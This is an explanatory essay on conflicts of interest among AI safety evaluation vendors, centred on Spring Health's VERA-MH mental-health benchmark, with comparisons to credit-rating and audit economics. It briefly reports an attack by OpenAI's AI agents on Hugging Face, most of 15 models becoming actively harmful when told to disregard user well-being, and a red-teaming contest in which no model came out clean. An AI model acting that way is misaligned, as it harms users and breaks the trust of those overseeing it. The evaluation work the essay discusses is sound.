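# Conflicts of interest when AI evaluation vendors also build the products they evaluate

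## What a conflict of interest is, and what evaluation vendors do

An evaluation vendor is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests AI systems and reports or sells the results. Some vendors also sell AI products, training data, clinical services or advice in the same market, which gives them a stake in the results. One example is Spring Health, a New York company that sells mental health care. In October 2025 it released VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how safely chatbots handle conversations about mental health (Spring Health, 2025). It developed the test with a council of people from healthcare, technology and ethics.

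*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's three steps. First, a chatbot plays a user in distress, following a persona written under clinical guidance. An AI judge (a language model that scores another model's answers against a written guide) then marks the conversation. Finally, software combines the marks from many conversations into one result. All nine researchers on the paper list Spring Health as an affiliation, though some also hold university posts. All ten researchers on *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues), the study meant to validate the test against human judgement, also list Spring Health.

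Spring Health helped write the test and also ran it on its own AI system, which it uses at intake and between therapy sessions. On a page for health plans, the company reports its score, describing a "journey to 82" through successive revisions. Its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* encourages employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the test when they choose AI products. None of this shows that Spring Health biased the test or its results in its own favor. The code is open, so a rival who suspects bias can look for it.

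### Ratings, benchmarks and audits

VERA-MH's personas, scoring guide and software make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules that anyone can run on many systems. The score of 82 is a rating, which is any published score, rank, grade or certificate for how safe a system is. A vendor can also issue a rating without a benchmark, for instance by asking a panel of clinicians for a grade.

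An audit is a formal check of a company's system or practices against stated requirements, and it ends in a signed report. An auditor may use benchmark results as evidence but, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, also has to check whether the system performs as the company claims, whether its data are adequate, whether anyone outside the development team reviews it, and whether the records are good enough to answer these questions. NTIA also says that audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Where no agreed standard exists, the auditor has to weigh many factors, and readers can learn little from the verdict unless they know its scope and method.

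Evaluation vendors do several kinds of work. OpenAI sorts its outside testing into independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI, also investigates incidents. Commercial contractors do similar work for paying clients. The rated company (the company whose system the vendor tests) could do much of this itself, and NTIA found in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones. NTIA argued for outside evaluation because a company may judge its own work more leniently and the public has less reason to believe the result.

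The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) valued independent tests as a check on companies' claims but judged the science too immature to certify a system as safe. Cotra (2026) went further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that, for the risk of losing control of AI, talk of "auditing" is premature while companies make no standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

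People who rely on ratings have less information than the vendors. Employers use ratings to choose a product, parents to decide whether a child may use one, and regulators to decide what to examine more closely. Spring Health itself argues that families, policymakers and the public should be able to learn whether a system has gone through rigorous testing. Few people who rely on a rating could repeat the test, and fewer could judge whether a clinician would agree with the scores. Knowing about a vendor's stake does not solve this. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told The Carlat Report that even when readers know an author has a financial conflict, "you don't know how to interpret it."

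The ratings discussed here concern emotional harm, meaning psychological damage linked to using a chatbot, including dependence, reinforced delusions and a mishandled suicidal crisis. A reply to someone in crisis can go wrong in a single message, whereas dependence may take months to develop. The current version of VERA-MH covers suicide risk in adults, so a high score is no evidence about, for example, a teenager's growing attachment to a chatbot. Millard Brown, Spring Health's chief medical officer, raises that wider concern in TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health*, saying that most general-purpose language models are meant to maximise the time people spend with them and reinforce what users seem to want to hear. He may well be right, but his company sells the alternative, and a reader cannot easily tell whether that interest shaped his claim.

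### Defining a conflict of interest

The standard definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) calls a conflict of interest a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional has a duty to serve. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes Thompson's examples of a patient's welfare and the validity of research as primary interests, and financial gain as a secondary one. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself; evaluators, for example, have to earn a living. Rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to observe and measure than ambition or friendship.

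In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, revised the definition to refer to a risk rather than a tendency. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence on professional judgement or actions. The committee states that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone, so nobody has to show that a particular person gave way. For an evaluation vendor, the primary interest is an accurate account of how safe a system is, for the sake of the people who will use it. The secondary interest might be revenue from a competing product, the next testing contract or a donor's goodwill. A vendor's other business can sway its ratings in quite different ways, but all of them fit this definition.

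A conflict of interest is different from error, bias and fraud. For example, a tester might work for a company that sells one chatbot and have to judge whether a rival chatbot replied safely to a user who hinted at suicide. If the tester simply misreads the reply, that is an error, and over hundreds of replies honest errors should fall in both directions. Bias pushes judgments in one direction. It is often unconscious, which is why the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* treats it as potentially a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct. Fraud is changing the rating on purpose. The conflict of interest exists before the tester reads the reply, because the tester's employer sells a competing product. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* says the conflict "lies in the situation" and not in anyone's behaviour. If the money does distort the rating,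 the National Academies committee holds that this becomes a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct, and needs different procedures.

Independence is the absence of such ties, and financial auditors have long distinguished two kinds. An evaluator is independent in fact if it has no tie that could sway its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable observer would not expect its ties to do so. A vendor with a secret contract appears independent but is not. An evaluator can also be independent in fact but not in appearance. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the attack, said that Christiano joined after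 the investigation ended. If so, the board seat itself may not have affected the findings, but a reader who later learns of the marriage will still wonder whether they were biased.

The National Academies committee requires anyone who reviews a conflicted professional's decisions to have both kinds of independence. It is wary of rules against "the appearance of a conflict", since almost anything can look suspicious to someone who does not know the facts. It instead considers how the situation would look to a reasonably informed observer.

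### Three test cases

A clinician at a therapy company who scores rival chatbots has a large conflict of interest under the definition, even if every score is fair and correct. The National Academies committee gives practical reasons for considering the clinician's employer as well as the scores, though doing so can seem unjust. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people who depend on a decision cannot check it, and those who can may only do so after the damage has occurred. Many decisions are also close calls, and whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who made them. These reasons all apply to a parent reading a chatbot score.

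A psychologist with no money at stake might be convinced that no machine should ever discuss suicide, and mark every chatbot down. This is bias without a financial conflict. Checking the psychologist's finances would not reveal it, but having a second person score the chatbots might. The line between bias and conflict of interest is not sharp, because the committee counts professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests. A psychologist who had built a career on warnings about chatbots would have something to lose if one scored well.

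The hardest case is a nonprofit whose donors hold shares in AI companies. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, though developers give it substantial free access to their models. When its donation rules were looser, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." The blogger Gyges (2026) is much harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, writing that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in AI safety, are investors in Anthropic, and that ten million dollars of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is unprovable. Coefficient Giving funds other nonprofits directly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists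 $22.7 million in general support from it in October 2026 alone.

The evaluator has an interest in its next grant, although it owns no shares. That interest creates a conflict only if the donor would reward a result that raises the share price, and a donor who pays for research into AI risk might equally reward an alarming result. The risk therefore seems real but indirect, and its direction is unclear. The size and regularity of the grants matter more than the donor's portfolio, since the National Academies committee considers long-term funding more likely to influence an institution than a single gift. A regulator would want to know about the tie, but it is a weaker reason for doubt than the therapy company's.

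Every evaluator wants something, such as fees, grants, tenure or influence, so a yes-or-no test for conflicts of interest would disqualify all of them. The committee rejects such a test and grades conflicts by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the discretion the professional has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone holds the professional to account.

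An academic's wish for recognition could bias a result in either direction, while a company that scores its own product against competitors gains only if its product compares well. Conflicts also differ in whether they can be avoided. The committee would sometimes let the inventor of a treatment help design an early trial, because the inventor's knowledge may be necessary to run it safely. Spring Health could make a similar case for writing a suicide-risk test, since it employs clinicians who know the subject. The case is much weaker for scoring its own product, because somebody else could have done that with the same open code. There is still a standard for "undue" influence, although the committee admits that applying it takes judgement.

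### The turn to outside evaluators in 2026

These questions mostly concerned specialists for years but became pressing in 2026, when AI developers began to offer outside evaluation as a main reason to trust them. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and letting them publish their findings. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Curi describes a race to become the trusted evaluators, in which some officials and executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the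 companies.

Under the arrangements so far, developers still control much of the evaluation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers a scheme that OpenAI launched in November, with assessors from four organisations it chose. Critics complain that the assessors have narrow remits and no access to internal messages. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. The law scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that seating auditors among staff was a recipe for "cultural capture".

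Most of that activity concerns catastrophic risks, and it is voluntary. For emotional harm, California lawmakers now require independent audits of companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so someone has to decide who counts as independent. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This is a sensible rule about ties to the rated company, but a vendor could follow it and still sell a competing chatbot or a service to fix the faults it finds.

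## Five ways a vendor's other business can sway its ratings

The table lists five kinds of conflict of interest a vendor can have and the direction each would push a rating if the vendor gave in to it.

| Conflict | How the vendor gains | Push on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own product | A high score helps to sell the product | Up |
| Rating a rival's product | A low score sends buyers to the vendor's own product | Down |
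| Selling the remedy | Bad results create demand for a fix, and good results later suggest that the fix worked | Down before the sale, up after it |
| Taking money or model access from the rated company | A satisfied company comes back | Up |
| Ownership and staff ties | Depends on whose shares the evaluator holds, or whose job offer it hopes for | Either way |

A vendor that rates its own product can usually get a high score without falsifying anything. If its chatbot is good at naming crisis hotlines, for example, the vendor can write a scoring guide that gives many points for naming hotlines and few for noticing that a user has become dependent. Credit rating agencies drew scrutiny after the 2008 financial crisis for helping to design securities they also rated. In *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, Shapiro and Josephson model an agency that does both jobs. They find that when the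 rule confining some investors to highly rated securities is lax, the agency fills the security with risky assets and does not inflate its rating.

Buyers compare products, so a low score for a rival helps the vendor nearly as much as a high score for itself. The vendor can lower a rival's score without falsifying any numbers, by choosing test conversations it already knows rivals handle badly or by testing an old version of the rival's product. The rival may also deserve its low score, since a company that builds chatbots for people in distress may well build a safer chatbot than a company that builds for the general public. The influence of the conflict is therefore hard to detect from the scores alone.

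A vendor may sell products or services that fix the faults its own tests report. At first it gains from alarming results, because a company with a failing score has a reason to buy help. After the sale, another failing score would suggest that the help was useless, so the vendor gains from a better one. If a chatbot's score rises from 55 to 80 after the purchase, the remedy may have worked, but the first test may also have been too harsh or the second too lenient. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI evaluators should not sell such services to the companies they evaluate. They draw an analogy with the US law that bars financial auditors from some kinds of consulting.

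A vendor can sell an evaluation at a loss to win other business from the client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "low-balling", in which accounting firms offer a cheap audit to start a relationship that becomes profitable later, through higher audit fees or sales of other services.

Being paid by the company it rates pushes a vendor's ratings up, because a client who dislikes the result can hire someone else next time. In credit ratings, this arrangement is called issuer-pays. Kalkar and colleagues describe something similar in AI, where the leading developers choose and pay for their own evaluations. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites clear precedents in other industries for auditors whose independence suffered because the audited company selected, paid or employed them.

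Access to a model can sway an evaluator much as a fee can, even if nobody makes a threat. An evaluator that refuses money from developers, as METR does, still needs their models, and a developer that dislikes one report can offer less time or information for the next. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited access to details of their models and demanded very fast work. Those reports show how much a developer can give or withhold, though not that any developer was punishing an evaluator.

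An evaluator who owns shares in the rated company gains from a high rating, and one who owns shares in its competitor gains from a low one. Clear rules do not always stop people from holding such shares. Bazerman and Lowenstein's *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* describes partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers who regularly held investments in firms they audited, although the standards plainly forbade it and the partners knew that regulators would check. Staff ties can also bias a rating either way. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the rated company has a reason to be generous, while one who left it after a quarrel may be harsh.

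### Why a harsh rating is no proof of independence

One firm can have several of these conflicts at once. Suppose a company sells a therapy chatbot, publishes a ranking of all such chatbots, sells consulting to the companies near the bottom, and gets early access to models from one large developer. It has reason to overrate its own product and the developer's, and to underrate everyone else's until they become clients, so most of its ratings would be low. A reader who took harsh ratings as a sign of independence would trust this company more than a vendor that had no side business and rated most chatbots acceptable.

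The conflicts in this example also push ratings in opposite directions. Because they affect different companies, the average score might be about right while the ranking is badly wrong. Sometimes two conflicts affect the same rating, as when the developer that grants access is also a competitor, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is stronger.

Harsh ratings can themselves be profitable. Credit rating agencies publish some unsolicited ratings, which the company did not request or pay for, and these tend to be lower than paid ones. In *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) modelled an agency that can issue such ratings and found that low ones benefit it in two ways. Companies will pay more for a favourable rating if they might otherwise receive a low unsolicited one. Investors also think better of the agency, because they take a low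 unsolicited rating as a sign that it resists the temptation to inflate its ratings.

Fulghieri and colleagues recount the case of the German insurer Hannover Re. Its former finance chief recalled a Moody's official saying in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover refused, and Moody's rated it anyway, at first one notch below Standard & Poor's rating and then lower. In March 2003 Moody's cut the rating by another three notches and the insurer's share price fell by 10%, while two agencies that Hannover paid kept their ratings high. Moody's may have been punishing Hannover, the paid agencies may have been too generous, or the agencies may have honestly disagreed.

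The low unsolicited ratings in the model are unbiased. Strong companies prefer to buy a good rating, so those that do not pay are mostly weak. Researchers can try to test whether an agency instead marks companies down for not paying by comparing how companies with the same rating do later. If it does, those that did not pay should do better than those that did. A similar check on chatbot ratings would need data on what happened to each chatbot's users, which outsiders seldom have.

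### When shading a rating pays

To shade a rating is to move it away from what the evidence supports, in either direction. A vendor that cares only about money will do so when

R > p × L

where R is the extra revenue that the shaded rating brings in, p is the chance that someone detects the shading, and L is what the vendor loses if caught, including future fees, customers and legal costs.

Suppose a vendor could earn an extra $600,000 by skewing a rating but would lose $10 million if exposed. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $500,000, so the vendor gains $100,000 on average by skewing the rating. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the vendor does better to be honest. The break-even chance is 6%, which is the extra revenue divided by the loss from exposure. A modest change in the chance of detection can therefore reverse the incentive, and a vendor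 has to guess what that chance is.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model a credit rating agency that sets a fee and then studies an investment, which gives it a private and imperfect signal of whether the investment is good. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer (the company selling the investment) pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that is honest about a bad investment earns nothing. Bolton and colleagues prove that the agency will call every investment good whenever its fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. That cost depends on how likely investors are to catch the agency and on the future profits it would then lose.

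The rule assumes the vendor doesn't care about honesty, which is unfair to many of the people who do this work. It is still useful because a regulator can often estimate a vendor's revenue, even though it cannot observe the vendor's character.

### Whether reputation keeps vendors honest

Credit rating agencies have long argued that they have too much to lose by misleading anyone, because their reputation is what they sell. An evaluation vendor can make the same argument, which in the formula amounts to claiming that L is so large that shading is never profitable. This is sometimes true, as in the example with a 10% chance of detection, but it fails in at least three situations.

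First, a vendor's other business can sway its ratings when this is unlikely to be detected. A bond either pays or defaults, and Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied. They call this assumption "somewhat extreme", since in practice a lie is hard to establish even then. It is harder still to establish when the rating concerns emotional harm. A person who becomes dependent on a highly rated chatbot may have been lonely and unwell before, and the chatbot may have changed since the test. A vendor whose rating looks wrong in hindsight can usually say that reasonable clinicians disagree, which will often be true.

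Timing also weakens the deterrent. A vendor that delivers an unwelcome rating may lose a client this month, whereas exposure for an inflated rating might come years later or never. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one. They add that an accounting firm may want to protect its name, while the individual auditor's career depends on keeping a particular client happy. The person who decides on the rating may therefore face a much smaller L than the firm.

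Reputation is also a weak restraint when a vendor's side revenue is large relative to its rating fees. Suppose the vendor in the invented example has a rating business worth only $2 million, and its other customers would stay after a scandal. Shading would then be profitable unless the chance of detection exceeded 30%. By 1999, according to Moore and colleagues, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenues and 70% of their profits. But the customers for those services might not have stayed after a scandal. Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, did not survive the scandal over Enron's accounts.

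*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, reputation restrains an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Both results make sense because other income can have either effect. Income that a scandal would destroy and a shaded rating would not increase adds to L and helps to keep the vendor honest. Income that grows when the vendor shades the rating adds to R. A therapy company's sales could do both, because a good score attracts customers and a scandal over a rigged score would drive them away. An outsider would have to look at the company's contracts and sales to judge which effect is larger.

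Mathis and colleagues also find that when complex products become an agency's main source of income, it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. An agency can build trust with honest ratings and then profit from it, so a vendor's clean record is weaker evidence than it appears. Losing its reputation does not necessarily make an agency stricter. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that Standard & Poor's eased its standards in one market after a damaging mistake there, and regained some of its business.

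The third situation is when buyers cannot judge quality. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an inflated rating, so the agency's profit from inflation comes from the trusting ones, and it is more likely to inflate ratings when there are more of them. Even a capable fund manager may take ratings at face value if their pay hardly depends on the investment's return, and some regulations push managers towards highly rated investments. An employer choosing a chatbot for its staff is in a similar position, because it bears little of the harm if the rating is wrong and may only need to show that it bought a rated product.

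When buyers cannot judge quality, published ratings can mislead even if every vendor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the issuer can see several ratings and publish only the best. For a simple product, the estimates nearly agree, and the issuer publishes them all because more information reassures buyers. Once the product is complex enough, the estimates differ so much that the issuer gains by hiding the low ones.

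Another invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 70, and each vendor's honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. One vendor's score will average 70, the better of two independent scores about 75.6, and the best of three about 78.5. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, the better of two would average just 71.1. More competition between vendors therefore makes the bias worse when the company can choose what to publish, especially when honest evaluators disagree widely.

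Buyers who know about the shopping can correct for it. Fulghieri and colleagues cite work by Sangiorgi and Spatt showing that this kind of inflation does no harm when investors are fully rational. But Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors may not notice the inflation when products become more complex, because ratings of the simpler products gave them no reason to suspect it. Parents and employers probably know less about how many tests a chatbot company commissioned than bond investors know about the ratings market.

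Reputation still curbs inflated ratings in Fulghieri and colleagues' model, but only partly, because investors cannot fully distinguish a bad rating from bad luck. Its strength also changes with the market. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation depends on factors such as current fee income, the chance that rated products fail, and expectations about the future. When investment is growing quickly in a new field and few products have visibly failed, a vendor has more to gain from giving a favourable rating and less chance of being caught.

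### Bias without calculation

The formula describes a vendor that weighs its options. Moore and colleagues argue that such deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors, and that unconscious bias is much more common. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically, usually without knowing it. They call the gradual result "moral seduction". In their example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts this partly to justify the earlier decision. By the fourth year the two are hiding a clear violation, although the auditor never decided to become corrupt.

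This makes a conflict difficult to prove. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditors' consulting work in 2000, lobbyists for the profession said there was no evidence that consulting had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that an auditor with an unconscious bias has no corrupt intent to record, and so will never write an incriminating email. Unconscious bias also limits what penalties can do. A larger L deters people who know they are shading a rating, but it may do little to deter people who believe their rating is fair.

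Experiments support the idea, with some qualifications. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases with no clear answer under the rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. But the employer was imaginary, and the consent form told everyone that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

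The same researchers then had members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Afterwards, the advisers privately estimated its value and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Advisers on a fixed fee were also biased, and the form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. A vendor that pays its evaluators a flat salary might therefore still get results that favour its side.

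Clinicians' ratings can also depend on who they think hired them. Murrie and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and misled them about whether the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools. In surveys cited in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and believed that willpower and introspection could correct it.

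The effect does not appear in every study. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the child's side or the court. The three groups' final ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly. But those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's account than those on the child's side did, and a structured method for comparing explanations did not significantly change this.

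## AI firms that sell both products and safety ratings

Several organisations that publish safety ratings of AI systems have another stake in the same market. Besides Spring Health, they include mpathic, a Seattle company that advises AI developers, and Building Humane Technology, a young company that hopes to certify AI systems. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, takes grants from AI companies, and Gray Swan sells security for AI agents. The table places each under the five kinds of conflict and adds ImpactBench, a university test led by the MIT Media Lab, for comparison.

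| Organisation | Who pays it | Whose systems it rates | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Health | Employers and health plans | Its own and general-purpose chatbots | Rating its own product; rating rivals |
| mpathic | AI developers | Leading developers', possibly including clients' | Money from rated companies; selling the remedy |
| Building Humane Technology | Not known | Leading developers' | None yet, but certification could bring money from rated companies |
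| Common Sense Media | Donors, including AI companies | Funders' and other companies' | Money from rated companies |
| Gray Swan | Businesses that use AI agents | Leading developers' | Selling the remedy |
| ImpactBench | Google's charitable arm, among others | Ten models from various developers | Possibly money from a rated company |

No public evidence shows that any of these organisations has distorted a rating. That is only mildly reassuring, since such bias is hard to detect from outside.

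### Spring Health's score for its own AI

Spring Health sells therapy, coaching and medication management to employers and health plans. Digital Health Insights reported that investors valued the company at $3.3 billion. In April 2026, Spring Health launched Guide, an AI product that supports people between therapy sessions. In the launch announcement, Spring Health (2026) told customers that it scores every AI capability in Guide on VERA-MH before releasing it. It also listed Target, Pfizer and Microsoft among the organisations that use its services. Microsoft also makes chatbots, so if Spring Health rated one, it would be rating a customer's product.

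The paper on VERA-MH appeared about three weeks after the launch. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that companies use benchmarks for publicity, especially when they release a test together with a product that scores highest on it, but say that VERA-MH "was not released in tandem with a specific model or product". This fairly describes the test's release in October 2025, but by the time the paper appeared, the company was using the test to sell Guide.

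Spring Health has two conflicts of interest because it rates the safety of both its own mental health AI and the alternatives a buyer might consider. *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, by chief product officer Gijo Mathew, reports that the company's AI first scored 76 out of 100, already higher than general-purpose chatbots. The score rose to 82 after staff changed what the AI tells a user between detecting a risk and handing over to a clinician. Mathew tells employers and health plans that the comparison with chatbots shows why they need tools designed by clinicians.

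The change that raised the score may well have made the product safer, but a company that knows the scoring guide can also improve its score by fixing only what the guide measures. Belli and colleagues warn about this themselves. The test uses a fixed set of 100 personas, so a developer could tune a chatbot to them. A company could also run the test several times and publish the best result, unless an independent party checks which version and settings it used. Mathew mentions no such check of the 82. The paper's main results cover one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Spring Health's own system.

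All ten researchers who validated the test declared that they held equity in Spring Health's parent company. The company paid for the study and employed the clinicians whose judgements served as the standard. The researchers disclosed all of this and listed the clinicians' shared employer as a limitation, since colleagues may agree with each other more than outsiders would. Some staff also work on both the benefits and the risks of chatbots. Four of the nine researchers on the VERA-MH paper helped write *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study by Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues.

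When Spring Health proposed VERA-MH in May 2025, it committed to giving up some control through an "independent, multi-stakeholder governance structure" with open nominations and strict conflict-of-interest policies. It later supported the creation of the AI in Mental Health Safety & Ethics Council, whose members advise on the test, and invited public comments for 60 days. The VERA-MH paper describes the comments and the open code but no independent body that governs the test, and the company still hosts the code. Such a body could overrule the company on scoring rules, which advisers can only object to.

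Control of VERA-MH would become more valuable if the government adopted the test. After the US House of Representatives passed a bill on children's online safety, Spring Health's deputy general counsel, Keri Wood, encouraged policymakers to strengthen the bill's disclosure rules and offered VERA-MH as one model. Wood also pointed out that the test covers only adults and that young people need a separate one, a limitation a company would not volunteer if it only wanted to promote its test.

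Two other facts count against the idea that Spring Health designed the test to win. VERA-MH scores only the text of a conversation, so the company's AI gets no credit for the clinician it can call in at any hour. A competitor also reports a higher score. According to AI Productivity's *New AI Therapy App Claims 95 on Mental Health Safety Benchmark*, The Path, a therapy start-up co-founded by the motivational speaker Tony Robbins, advertises a score of 95, against 65 for the best consumer chatbots.

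The Path has its own reason to publish a high score. If both companies' figures are right, specialist products do better on this test than general-purpose ones. This may be because they are safer, or because a test written by a specialist company rewards what such companies already do. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The same question arises with Sword Health, another health company, which tested 12 leading language models on its own benchmark, MindEval. HIT Consultant reports that all of them averaged below 4 out of 6.

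### Who pays mpathic

Clinical psychologists founded mpathic, which sells AI developers "human data and evaluation services", in which experts help train and test models. On 12 May 2026 it released mPACT, a set of benchmarks on suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes mpathic as a for-profit company that leading AI labs pay for advice on high-risk conversations. The models mpathic rated also came from leading labs. It did not rate a product of its own, but it has a reason to keep its clients happy.

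mpathic discloses part of this in a note at the end of its *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026). The company writes that it works with several leading labs whose models "may have been independently evaluated" in mPACT, and that it applies the same standards "regardless of commercial relationship". It does not name the labs, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide risk, is a client.

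A list of mpathic's clients would let readers compare those clients' scores with other developers' scores. The comparison would prove little, because mpathic tested only six models and its clients might do better because its advice works. It would still be more useful than a general statement that conflicts may exist.

Outsiders would also find mPACT harder to check than VERA-MH. mpathic offers its data to people it considers qualified, while anyone can download Spring Health's code. mPACT also uses clinicians where VERA-MH uses software. According to Axios, 50 licensed clinicians designed the 300 role plays in the suicide test. Human judgement may well improve the test, but a sceptic would have to hire clinicians to repeat it.

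mpathic sells the remedy as well. Its announcement reports that leading chatbots mostly avoid harm but need more support in high-risk conversations, and this support is roughly what the company provides. Grin Lord, its chief executive, drew the practical conclusion in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready*, telling labs to "get clinicians in there to actually improve them in real time".

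A mixed verdict suits a company in this position because it doesn't offend clients and leaves work to be done, but it may also be correct. Six months earlier, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab had tested four chatbots with teenagers in mind. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports much the same pattern, in which chatbots replied better to explicit talk of suicide than to scattered signs of other conditions. Common Sense Media has different interests from mpathic, so their agreement makes it less likely that mpathic's business explains its main finding. The agreement is weaker evidence for mpathic's ranking of the models.

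### Certificates and security products

Building Humane Technology is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It was about a year old when it released HumaneBench, an open-source test of whether language models protect people's well-being. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that the company eventually wants to offer a "Humane AI" certification that developers would work towards and users could look for. The company is also developing technical steps that developers can take to make their models more humane.

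The certification was still a plan in December 2025, and Rumage does not say who would pay for it. If developers paid, the arrangement would be issuer-pays. If the company also charged them for help with passing, it would be selling the remedy. Neither conflict exists until the company starts charging, though the hope of future customers could already influence a test. HumaneBench's results show little sign of that influence. When researchers told 15 models to disregard people's well-being, more than two-thirds became actively harmful, and only four held up, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company trying to please future customers would probably have passed more models.

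The same conflict can arise in ratings unrelated to emotional harm. Gray Swan offers businesses a service that attacks their AI agents to find weaknesses and blocks violations of their policies while the agents run. It also publishes tests of the models behind such agents. In March 2026, it reported that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in a contest, and that "no model came out clean".

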